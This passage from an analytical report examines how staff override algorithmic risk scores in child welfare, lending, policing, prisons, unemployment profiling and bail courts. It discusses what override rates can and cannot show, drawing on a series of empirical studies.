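In November 2018 the county replaced the model and introduced two protocols. Later versions of the tool predict only removal from home. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child of about 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software pre-selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software pre-selects closing the case. Only a supervisor can change either choice, so a screener now needs a supervisor's approval to investigate some low-scoring families as well as to close high-scoring cases. Until the county widened it in October 2019, the low-risk protocol covered only families with scores up to 10 and no child under 12.

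*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared the period before any tool was in use with the period after that change. They used the new model to score the older cases too.

| Risk category | Investigated before any tool | Investigated under the protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% |
| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% |
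| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% |
| High, no protocol | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% |

Before the tool, screeners treated the two highest groups almost identically. Afterwards they investigated far more of the families under the high-risk protocol and hardly any more of those just below it. The protocol probably caused much of this difference. Families in the top group have higher scores, but a gradual rise in risk would not produce a jump of 29 points between neighboring categories. There is no such jump at the bottom of the scale, where investigations also fell among low-scoring families outside the protocol.

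Decision-makers may find it easy to set aside scores that don't set a default decision. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score.

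Much else changed between the two periods compared in Allegheny, which are three years apart. The second period includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county changed several other rules, including how it handles new reports about families with open cases. After adjusting for the kinds of cases in each period, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated the rise for the high-risk protocol at 21 points instead of 31.

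Before the tool, the county removed a child within 180 days in 7.1 percent of the high-risk cases that it had closed. Under the protocols, which required a supervisor's approval to close such cases, the share fell to 2.8 percent, as one would expect if supervisors approved closures only for the safer families. But removals became rarer in most groups, including high-risk families that the county had investigated, and the share of closed high-risk cases that led to a new report stayed at about 36 percent. The figures are consistent with supervisors having chosen carefully but do not prove that they did.

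Supervisors still regularly override both protocols. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, presents the tool as one that county staff currently use and describes the score as a support for professional judgment.

### The dispute over race

The American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The county replies that the tool has narrowed racial gaps, citing Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), who estimated that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk calls shrank from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a smaller change across all calls, from 5.0 points to 3.4, and that change could be due to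 chance.

The two sides partly make different comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring calls, keeping the total number of investigations the same. It would have investigated 66 percent of calls involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. The actual gap was 9 points both before and after the county adopted the tool. Following the scores alone would therefore have produced a wider gap than the screeners did, as the critics fear, but the gap did not widen when screeners used the tool. Nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so these studies can't establish what the gap should be.

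### Risk managers at a European bank

The approver's effect is easier to isolate in lending. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications that a major European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered facts about the customer and the property, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The bank used these two numbers to classify applications as green, yellow or red. The officer could approve green applications alone, yellow ones (about 11 percent) needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank rejected red ones outright.

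Berg used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Yellow customers were riskier to begin with, so comparing all yellow loans with all green ones would reveal little about the risk managers' effect. Customers with ratings of 5 and 6 are nearly alike, but from May 2009, among those who wanted to borrow between 90 and 100 percent of the property's value, customers rated 5 were green and those rated 6 were yellow. Without risk managers, defaults should rise a little from 5 to 6, as they do along the rest of the scale. A sudden fall at that point suggests that the approval requirement made a difference, provided nothing else changes there. Bank staff told Berg that the cut-off had no other use, such as setting interest rates.

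| Rating | Defaults within two years, before May 2009 (officer decides on both) | Defaults within two years, from May 2009 (rating 6 needs approval) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% |

Loans to customers rated 6, which a risk manager had to approve, defaulted less often than loans to customers rated 5, despite the worse rating. Berg estimates that the requirement cut the odds of default by 66 percent, or about 2.8 percentage points. This exceeds the 1.8-point difference in the table because customers rated 6 would otherwise have defaulted more often than those rated 5. A separate comparison, between loans that came under the requirement in May 2009 and loans whose treatment stayed the same, gives a reduction of almost 60 percent.

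The design fails if officers can choose which side of the cut-off a customer lands on. Suppose an officer expects a risk manager to reject a weak customer rated 6, and adjusts the inputs until the system returns a 5. The weak loan then counts among the green ones and makes them look worse, so the risk managers appear to have achieved more than they did. Berg could see every set of inputs an officer entered, so he used the first set to predict whether an application would need approval, and based the estimate on that prediction instead of the final rating. The effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points in comparable models. This method accounts for officers who changed their entries after seeing a bad result, but not for those who knew the table and entered flattering figures the first time.

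Fewer defaults are not necessarily good for a bank, which could avoid them altogether by not lending. Berg makes a rough calculation for loans that would default at a rate of 5 percent without review. If risk managers halve that rate among the loans they approve, he estimates that the rejected loans would have defaulted at a rate of 15 percent over two years. That figure is correct if the bank rejects one application in five, but his formula assumes one in three, which gives 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, or 5 percent a year, a loss of about 30 percent on each default would cost the bank 1.5 percent of the money lent each year, more than its margin of roughly 1 percent. Rejecting these customers as a group was therefore probably profitable, even though 85 to 90 of every 100 would have kept up their payments for at least two years.

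### What makes an approver more than a delay

The bank's risk managers worked in a single city and never spoke to customers, but they received every document and could call or email the loan officer. In one of Berg's examples, a risk manager noticed that an applicant's rent from another apartment had been counted twice as income, and rejected the loan. In another, a young couple on fixed-term contracts applied for €500,000 with no savings to contribute. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw excellent degrees and internships at renowned firms, and approved the loan. The score took account of neither the error nor the CVs, so the risk managers' decisions improved on it in both cases.

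Risk managers also had a reason to look for problems. The bank paid loan officers for volume, so they gained little by reporting that a house needed expensive repairs. Risk managers earned a fixed salary and were blamed if too many loans failed. That alone would have encouraged them to refuse every application, but they had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share, and they approved about 80 percent. Berg argues that these opposed incentives explain the result, rather than greater expertise. If expertise were the reason, risk managers should have made more difference to the loans of inexperienced officers, and they did not. This test is indirect because Berg measured experience by the number of applications an officer had recently handled.

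Some of the improvement may have come from applications that officers never sent because they expected a refusal. That effect would come from the burden of asking, but it would also depend on scrutiny. An officer who knows that the risk manager will find the needed repairs has reason to hold back that application in particular. If the manager signs everything, the officer has no more reason to hold back bad applications than good ones. Scrutiny can also discourage officers from learning about their customers, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts. If that happened at this bank, the harm was smaller than the benefit.

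A second judgment can come from peers instead of a supervisor. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills (2025) studied in *Better Together?*, a team of child-protection workers hears the full account of the allegation read aloud before anyone looks up the score. The team then discusses the case until all its members agree. Workers can disagree with the model without filing a request, and everyone can form a view of the family before seeing the score. Requiring unanimity also takes staff time, and a lone dissenter may give in to the group.

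An organization can't tell from the number of overrides whether its approver screens out bad requests or only discourages officers from asking. Suppose a bank's officers want to exceed the limit in 100 cases, and they are right in 60 and wrong in 40. One manager signs every request but takes a week, and the delay discourages officers from asking in half the cases of each kind, so the bank makes 30 good exceptions and 20 bad ones. A second manager reads the file, answers the same day, and approves 54 of the good requests and 10 of the bad. The first manager allows fewer exceptions, 50 instead of 64, and so looks stricter, but 40 percent of them are mistakes, compared with 16 percent of the second manager's. To tell the two apart, the bank would have to record refused requests as well as approved ones and check later how the loans turned out.

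## Override rates: what has been measured and what a rate can show

The override rate is the easiest answer to give when someone asks whether an organization's staff really decide. Published rates range from below 1 percent to about 30 percent, with the Allegheny hotline near the top at a quarter to a third. These rates differ in what they count as an override and in how often staff had a good reason for one, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that staff are more independent.

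### Rates in five settings

| Setting | Date | Form of limit | Who may depart from the output | Denominator | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, sorting of unemployed people | Reported in 2015 | Soft limit, with a written reason | Job-center counselor | All profiling cases | 0.58% |
| Spain, police protection from domestic violence (VioGén) | Study from 2014 | Minimum level, which officers may raise | Police officer | Cases assessed | About 5% |
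| Catalonia, risk ratings of prisoners (RisCanvi) | Official's estimate, about 2021 | Advice | Prison staff called validators | Cases assessed | 5% or less |
| Georgia (US), supervision of parolees | Releases from 2013 to 2015 | Advice | Parole officer | 8,352 cases near a score threshold | 26% |
| US, release before trial | Trial results published in 2023 and 2025 | Advice | Judge | Cases in which the judge saw the recommendation | 30% |

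According to GISWatch, Polish job centers used a scoring program between 2014 and 2019 to decide what kinds of help an unemployed person could apply for. It sorted people into three profiles. About a third of them were put in the profile that excluded them from most assistance programs, and they had no right of appeal. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counselors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. To do so, a counselor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes.

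Yet 49.3 percent of the counselors had changed a profile at least once, so about half were willing to override the program, though they rarely did. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor. If a counselor profiled each of them once, a rate of 0.58 percent comes to 1.4 changes per counselor, or about three for each counselor who made any.

VioGén estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form, and the system returns a risk level, which determines how the police protect the woman. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same percentage and concludes that the decision is being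 left to an algorithm.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and the rating informs decisions on parole and temporary leave. About 750 people work with the tool, and around 100 of them, the validators, decide whether its result fits the facts their colleagues entered. An official of the regional justice department estimates that validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This is one person's impression, so it deserves less weight than the Polish count.

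The American rates are several times higher. In Georgia, each parolee's recommended supervision level (standard, high or specialized) depends on a score from 1 to 10, and officers may choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 parolees whose scores lay near the boundary between two levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26 percent of them, choosing a stricter level for 1,254 and a more lenient one for 941. The rate for all parolees is probably lower, because near a boundary even a slight disagreement with the score can justify a different level.

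The 30 percent override rate comes from the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that when judges saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, they followed them 70 percent of the time. The review also finds frequent overrides in other American studies, and little sign that judges rely too much on the tools.

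### Rules that allow changes in one direction only

Spanish officers may raise VioGén's risk level but may not lower it. The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an Interior Ministry order that took effect on June 30, 2025. The system assigns a low, medium, high or extreme level, which officers may raise if they see signs of danger that the form's questions do not capture. The same rule applies at each reassessment. Each level requires the police to take certain protective measures, and officers may add others.

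Under the Spanish rule, an officer who thinks the level is too high can't record that opinion as an override. If Georgia had the same rule, only its 1,254 stricter decisions would count as overrides, and its rate would fall from 26 to 15 percent even though the officers' opinions hadn't changed. The 95 percent figure that concerns Eticas Foundation includes both cases in which the officer agreed with the level and cases in which the officer thought it was too high but couldn't lower it.

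Officers have room to raise the risk level in most cases. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), 89,006 of the 104,770 active cases, or 85 percent, were at the low level on October 31, 2025, and only 23 were at the extreme level. But a higher level obliges the police to do more. If the required measures exceed what the officers on the case can provide, they must tell whoever controls the staff and equipment, and record the problem. An override in Spain therefore creates extra work for the officer's own unit, which may discourage some justified overrides.

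The share of assessments that officers change can also be very different from the share of women whose level they change. By January 2025 the police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, or between eight and nine per woman. If officers raised the level in 5 percent of assessments, and each assessment were independent of the others, about a third of the women would have had their level raised at least once. The changes probably cluster in the same cases, so the share would be smaller.

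### How often the model is wrong

Staff who use an accurate model have fewer reasons to override it. Comparing two override rates fairly would therefore require knowing how many model errors each group of staff had the chance to correct, which is hard to establish.

According to a 2014 official report described by AlgorithmWatch, RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77 percent of prisoners who reoffended and a low rating to 57 percent of those who did not. An outside researcher pointed out that 82 percent of the people with medium or high ratings did not reoffend. These figures imply that roughly 11 in every 100 prisoners reoffended, and that the rating failed to match the outcome for roughly 41. If validators disagree with the tool in at most 5 cases out of 100, they leave at least 36 of those mismatches uncorrected.

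That does not prove the validators were rubber-stamping. A medium rating may be right for a prisoner with a one-in-five chance of reoffending, even if he does not go on to reoffend. Validators could improve on the tool only where they knew, or could have found out, something that made its estimate unreasonable at the time. The 41 mismatches include an unknown number of such cases.

The number of mismatches also depends on how reoffending is defined. Singh and Castillo (2026) followed 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, and counted people who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. By that measure, 39 percent reoffended, not 11 percent. They also mention a 2024 external audit that found a high rate of false negatives, people RisCanvi rated as safe who then reoffended. The tool is still in use,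 so its validators can still miss such errors.

Spain has a similar problem with rare outcomes. A leaked document from 2014 showed that 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker had been assigned a low or unspecified risk level. Officers could have corrected these errors, because they were allowed to raise the level, though not to lower it. But the psychologist in charge of VioGén estimates that only about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting, so raising the level in all 14 cases would hardly have changed the override rate.

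### Disagreements that leave no record

Staff can change a result without overriding it. For *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) held focus groups with professionals who use a prison risk tool. They disguised the tool's name, but the published version (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as the Catalan one. Some professionals said they "compensate" a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matches what they consider right for the person. The records then show agreement between staff and tool, although the staff decided first and adjusted the item values to fit. Some of the official's 95 percent may consist of such cases.

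Polish counselors had similar discretion over the answers they entered. The software filled in 8 of the 24 answers from existing records, and counselors filled in the rest by interviewing the unemployed person, who could not see the possible answers. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counselor sometimes entered "too much competition" instead. Such choices affected the profile but were not counted in the 0.58 percent override rate.

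In Spain, officers may redo VioGén's first form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours to replace "don't know" answers with facts, and only the final version goes into the case file. The risk level can therefore fall between the first version and the last, although no officer may lower it by hand.

Staff can sometimes get the outcome they want without an override. Polish job centers could offer people in the first profile, the most employable group, services meant for the second if they thought it worthwhile. A counselor who disagreed with a first-profile result could therefore often act on her view without changing the profile.

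The rate also omits every case in which someone disagreed with the result but left it unchanged. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that counselors seldom changed a profile partly because they had to justify the change in writing, which took time and could be inspected by the ministry. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and more than two-thirds took four minutes or less in 2015, so even a short written explanation would have added noticeably to the work on a case.

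### Agreement without deference

A low override rate may mean that the staff would have reached the same result alone. In the pretrial study, judges who saw the recommendations made errors about as often as those who did not, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Measuring how much the advice influenced the judges requires knowing how often those who did not see it reached the recommended decision anyway. If they did so in 68 percent of cases, for example, then most of the 70 percent agreement would have occurred without the advice.

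Experiments can separate agreement from influence by asking people for a judgment before showing them an algorithm's estimate. Final answers alone would not show how many people changed their minds. Portela and colleagues had participants estimate the risk of violent reoffending in eleven cases, then showed most of them the algorithm's estimate and let them revise their own. Experts in criminology and prison work revised 37 percent of their predictions, online participants about 26 percent and data scientists 13 percent. The expert group had only 29 members, so the exact figures matter less than the method.

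Participants' initial estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for each case, also moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases. They were apparently learning to predict its output. Prison staff who have filled in the same 43 items for years may well do the same. If so, neither their first impressions nor their final decisions are fully independent of the tool.

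A tool's influence can also fade. Under Kentucky's bail reform, judges had to give a reason when they departed from the recommended terms of release. Stevenson (2018), as summarized in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice. An override rate from the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that sentencing recommendations to judges in Virginia also lost some of their effect over time.

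Judges may also follow a recommendation partly because it protects them. The economist Alex Albright, who also studied the Kentucky reform, found evidence that a lenient recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model similarly follows harsh recommendations to avoid blame. Both motives reduce overrides, even if the judge doesn't believe the score. A court that wants to understand its judges should at least count departures from lenient and harsh recommendations separately.

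### Two offices with the same rate

Suppose two offices each make 10,000 decisions and override the model in 300 of them, a rate of 3 percent. A model output counts as an error here if a careful person with the available information would have overridden it.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 300 | 1,000 |
| Errors that staff overrode | 250 | 60 |
| Errors that staff missed | 50 | 940 |
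| Overrides of sound results | 50 | 240 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

Staff in A corrected 83 percent of the model's errors, and staff in B corrected 6 percent. Most of B's overrides also made things worse. The rate conceals this because it adds up two different things:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of results that are wrong, d is the share of wrong results that staff override, and f is the share of sound results that they override. In A, e is 3 percent, d is 83 percent and f is about 0.5 percent. In B, e is 10 percent, d is 6 percent and f is 2.7 percent. The override rate alone can't determine these three values, however precisely the office measures it.

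An office like B is plausible. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports Sele and Chugunova's finding that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Staff who behave that way can have a reasonable override rate and still leave the worst errors uncorrected.

A reviewer who examined the 300 overrides would find that B's were mostly bad, but would not find the 940 errors that staff left uncorrected. To find them, the reviewer would have to examine decisions in which staff followed the model, and each office has 9,700 of those. In a random sample of 200 from each office, the reviewer should expect to find about 1 missed error in A and 19 in B.

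The sample is small, but the difference between A and B is so large that chance would rarely obscure it. A would produce three errors or fewer in about 98 of 100 such checks, and B would produce at least ten in about 99. The review takes 100 hours at half an hour per file. The sample is much less useful for measuring how well A performs. If it contains one error, the estimate is that the whole office missed about 49 errors and that A corrects 84 percent of errors. If it contains three, those estimates change to about 146 and 63 percent. An office that needs a precise figure has to review more files.

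The reviewers also have to recognize an error when they see one. If they see the model's result before they read the file, they may defer to it just as the staff did. They can also find only what someone wrote down. The loan officer who read the caterer's hospital contract, kept quiet about it and approved $40,000 may have left no trace of the contract. If so, the reviewer will count her decision as sound. The check therefore tends to miss the cases where private information mattered most.

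One remedy is for staff to record a provisional decision before the model's result appears. Suppose provisional decisions differ from the result in 900 of 10,000 cases, and staff override the result in 300 of those. In the other 600, staff either came to agree with the result or found overriding it too much trouble, and the office can interview them about a sample of these cases. Recording a provisional decision takes a little time in every case, and it becomes less informative if staff learn to anticipate the tool's results, as the participants in Portela and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

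### What bank supervisors require

Banking rules require much more than an override rate. Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own credit ratings to calculate its capital requirement must document the situations in which staff may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and name the people who approve these overrides. It must record each override and who was responsible for it, then analyze how the overridden loans perform, including a separate analysis for each responsible person.

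Because the rule mentions inputs, a banker who uses judgment to adjust an entry and get a better rating has made an override, and the bank should record it. If Catalonia's prisons followed the same principle, their records would include the compensating that staff described in the focus groups. Someone still has to admit to the adjustment or detect it.

Article 174 of the same regulation requires human review of ratings produced by statistical models, to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses. Reviewers must also consider relevant information that the model leaves out. This review is similar to the check of untouched decisions in the two offices, though the article does not set a sample size. Both articles cover ratings, not loan approvals, but where the rating determines how much an officer may lend, overriding the rating also changes the limit.

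The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks of the euro area under these rules. In guidelines issued in 2017, the European Banking Authority added that a bank should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model and take action if staff exceed it. A maximum helps prevent staff from waiving limits so often that the limits have no effect. It would not have distinguished office A from office B, since both would pass a maximum of 5 percent.

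Under the 2011 US guidance on model risk, a high override rate was often a sign that a model needed revision. So were overrides that consistently improved on the model, because the bank could then probably build what the staff knew into the model. The guidance that replaced the 2011 document in 2026 does not cover simple arithmetic or fixed rules, so a bank whose limits rest on those has to look elsewhere for instructions on overrides, such as the FDIC's credit-card manual.

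FICO lists the questions a lender should expect from its regulator: what the override policy is, who has authority to approve an override, how many overrides there are each month, and how the lender knows that each type is appropriate. As a benchmark for the last question, FICO says that customers whom staff accept despite a score below the cut-off should perform no worse than those just above it. If 4 percent of customers just above the cut-off default, no more than 4 percent of those accepted below it should default.

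Refusals are harder to judge, because the lender can't observe whether a refused customer would have repaid. FICO suggests that a lender whose staff refuse many applicants above the cut-off score approve a small portion of them anyway and track their repayment. If these customers repay as well as others with similar scores, the staff have been refusing good customers. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, but it can usually afford to. A parole board could hardly run the same test, because it would have to release prisoners whom its members consider dangerous.

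Article 172 requires tracking each person's overrides separately, but the number per person can be small. If an officer makes 12 exceptions in a year, each with a 5 percent chance of default, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one defaults, giving the officer a default rate of 8 percent or more. A bank that judged her on a single year would often mistake bad luck for bad judgment, so it needs several years of data or a comparison of many officers who handle similar loans.

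### Whether a very low rate signals rubber-stamping

Each override can correct at most one error, so the share of errors that staff corrected through overrides is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. In Poland's program, counselors overrode 0.58 percent of profiles. If the program gave the wrong profile to 2 percent of people, counselors corrected at most 0.58 / 2, or 29 percent, of the errors. If it was wrong for 10 percent, they corrected at most 6 percent. But if it was wrong for only 0.6 percent, they could have corrected nearly all the errors.

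A very low rate is therefore a warning only when there is independent reason to think that errors are common, as there was in Poland. The questionnaire omitted some circumstances that make it hard to find work, such as a criminal record, and many interviews were too short for counselors to ask all the questions properly. It seems likely that far more than 0.58 percent of the profiles were wrong. But the low rate can't establish that counselors simply accepted the profiles, because they also used their discretion to influence the answers, and that influence was large.

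The case that VioGén's officers are too passive is weaker. They raised the risk level in 5 percent of cases, which would be far too few if a quarter of the levels were too low, but about right if only 5 percent were. The figure also dates from 2014, before several revisions of the system. A 2019 revision lets the system raise the level automatically when the answers resemble those in earlier killings. Such a revision could lower the override rate by making some overrides unnecessary, so officers would look more passive even though the system had improved.

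Rare overrides can also follow a clear pattern. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of 15,744 offenders in Quebec, found that staff seldom overrode the risk assessment and did so under a few specific combinations of circumstances. Staff who override everything in one narrow category and nothing elsewhere may be applying an unwritten policy. Their supervisor would learn more from a list of those cases than from the overall rate.

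Override rates are most useful for comparing one office with itself over time. If the model, the rules and the kinds of cases stay the same, the office avoids most of the differences that make comparisons between countries unreliable. FICO treats a rising rate as a possible sign that staff have lost confidence in the model or that the model has deteriorated. A sudden fall deserves the same attention, for instance after managers introduce a longer form or start judging staff by how many cases they close.

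A direct test of rubber-stamping is to give staff cases in which the model's answer is known to be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends such cases for training, and says that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose managers track how many cases they process. An office could mix 50 invented files with planted errors into the normal workload and stop them before any decision took effect. Staff who catch 45 of them are paying attention, even if their ordinary override rate is half a percent. If they catch five, the office still has to find out whether they missed the other errors or noticed them and did not think an override was worth the trouble.

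## Whether overrides improve on the model

A file with a planted error has a known right answer, but in real cases the decision itself often makes the right answer impossible to learn. Nobody finds out whether a defendant jailed until trial would have come back to court, or whether a customer refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for people whom someone chose to release or lend to.

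### Estimating what the algorithm would have achieved

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and jailing the other 200. The judge also releases 800, but she jails 100 people it recommended releasing and releases 100 it recommended jailing. Of the 800 she releases, 120 (15 percent) miss a court date or get arrested again. These were 95 of the 700 the algorithm also recommended releasing, and 25 of the 100 it recommended jailing.

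If the court had followed the algorithm, the total would have been those 95 plus however many of the 100 people she jailed would have caused trouble. The algorithm's rate is therefore between 12 percent (95 in 800), if none of them would have, and 24 percent (195 in 800), if all of them would have. Her overrides helped if more than 25 of the 100 would have caused trouble and did harm if fewer would have, but the court's records don't contain that number. Estimating it from similar defendants whom she released doesn't solve the problem, because she may have jailed these 100 for a good reason that isn't in the data.

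Random assignment of cases to judges offers a way around this problem. Suppose a second judge in the same court releases everyone the algorithm would release. Because cases are assigned at random, her defendants resemble the first judge's. If 13 percent of her defendants whom the algorithm would release go on to cause trouble, the algorithm would have had roughly the same rate with the first judge's cases, which is better than the first judge's own 15 percent.

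Few judges are that lenient, so researchers combine data from many judges. They take defendants whose risk scores fall below some cut-off and plot each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those she released. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. Repeating this for other cut-offs gives the estimated misconduct rate under the algorithm at any release rate.

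Comparing a judge with the algorithm at her own release rate also avoids mistaking leniency for poor judgment. A lenient judge overrides many recommendations to detain simply because she wants to release more people. Since she and the algorithm release the same share of defendants in this comparison, it tests only whether she picks the right ones.

### Bail judges and hiring managers

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations, or 18 percent overall. Without random assignment, the data would have shown only that between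 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

With it, the estimate is 90 percent. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 2.4-point figure is fairly secure, but the 69 percent figure has a wide margin of error, from about 40 percent to nearly 100.

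The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues allowed for the possibility that judges had another aim, such as preventing violence, by counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each offense by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same risk, so the less accurate judges had not given up accuracy for racial fairness.

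But these judges had little opportunity to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions during it. A loan officer who has visited a caterer and read its hospital contract has had much more opportunity, so the 90 percent figure shouldn't be applied to her.

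The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, like the two invented offices that both had a rate of 3 percent. Hiring may be different. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who more often hired against the result of a job test ended up with worse hires. In the 2022 version of their paper, Angelova and colleagues caution that this study and others like it can't quantify how much discretion changes the accuracy of decisions. Even if managers with high override rates do worse overall, some of their exceptions may be excellent, and a manager who rarely overrides the test may be missing good candidates.

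### Lenders who can adjust the figure

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomized trial of discretion in lending. The trial included 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit and subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit line. From November 30, 2018, a random half of the companies could use an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended line, and Credit2B told them to use it to reflect private information. The other half saw only the recommendation.

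Some companies required staff to follow the recommendation strictly. Others allowed small departures, or larger ones with a senior manager's approval. Many approval procedures required a copy of the credit report, and moving the slider changed the figure in that report. The slider therefore made departures easier without formally giving anyone more authority.

Companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18 percent more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Payment defaults, meaning bills that became up to 30 days overdue, then fell by 13 percent more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The cuts and increases left their total lending about the same, so this difference can't have come just from lending less.

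The improvement came from private businesses with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts. It made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But sales orders also grew by 68 percent more at the companies with the slider, so some may have accepted late payment in exchange for business. An override that looks like a mistake when judged only by defaults can still benefit the organization.

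The follow-up lasted only two months, and Costello and colleagues inferred use of the slider from the amounts lent because the system didn't save the adjustments. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider gave anyone new discretion. Before the trial, actual credit already differed from the recommendation by more than 50 percent on average, and the control group could still depart from it. The slider may simply have reminded staff that they were free to disagree. The extra departures were nearly three times as large for new customers as for long-standing ones, and seemed larger for listed companies than for private ones. Sutherland points out that one would expect the opposite if staff were using knowledge built up over years of dealing with obscure businesses. Costello and colleagues' explanation is that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while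 the model has few past transactions to learn from.

Both accounts fit the finding that the slider reduced defaults. But if Sutherland is right, a company might get the same benefit from a reminder, without relaxing any limit. Another field experiment, reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), gives this some support. Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

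At a Chinese small-business lender, loan officers made all decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough and refused too many of them. The company then hired new officers, who see the AI's recommendation, meet the applicant online for about 30 minutes, and make the final decision.

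Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analyzed about 18,500 loans that these officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of them. The officers also offered more generous terms.

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
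| Average profit per loan | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' terms were more profitable than the AI's in 52 percent of cases but earned less on average, by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent. A small number of loans caused the shortfall. In the worst 1 percent of cases, the officer's terms earned less than the AI's by more than 27 percent of the loan, while in the best 1 percent they earned more by over 11 percent.

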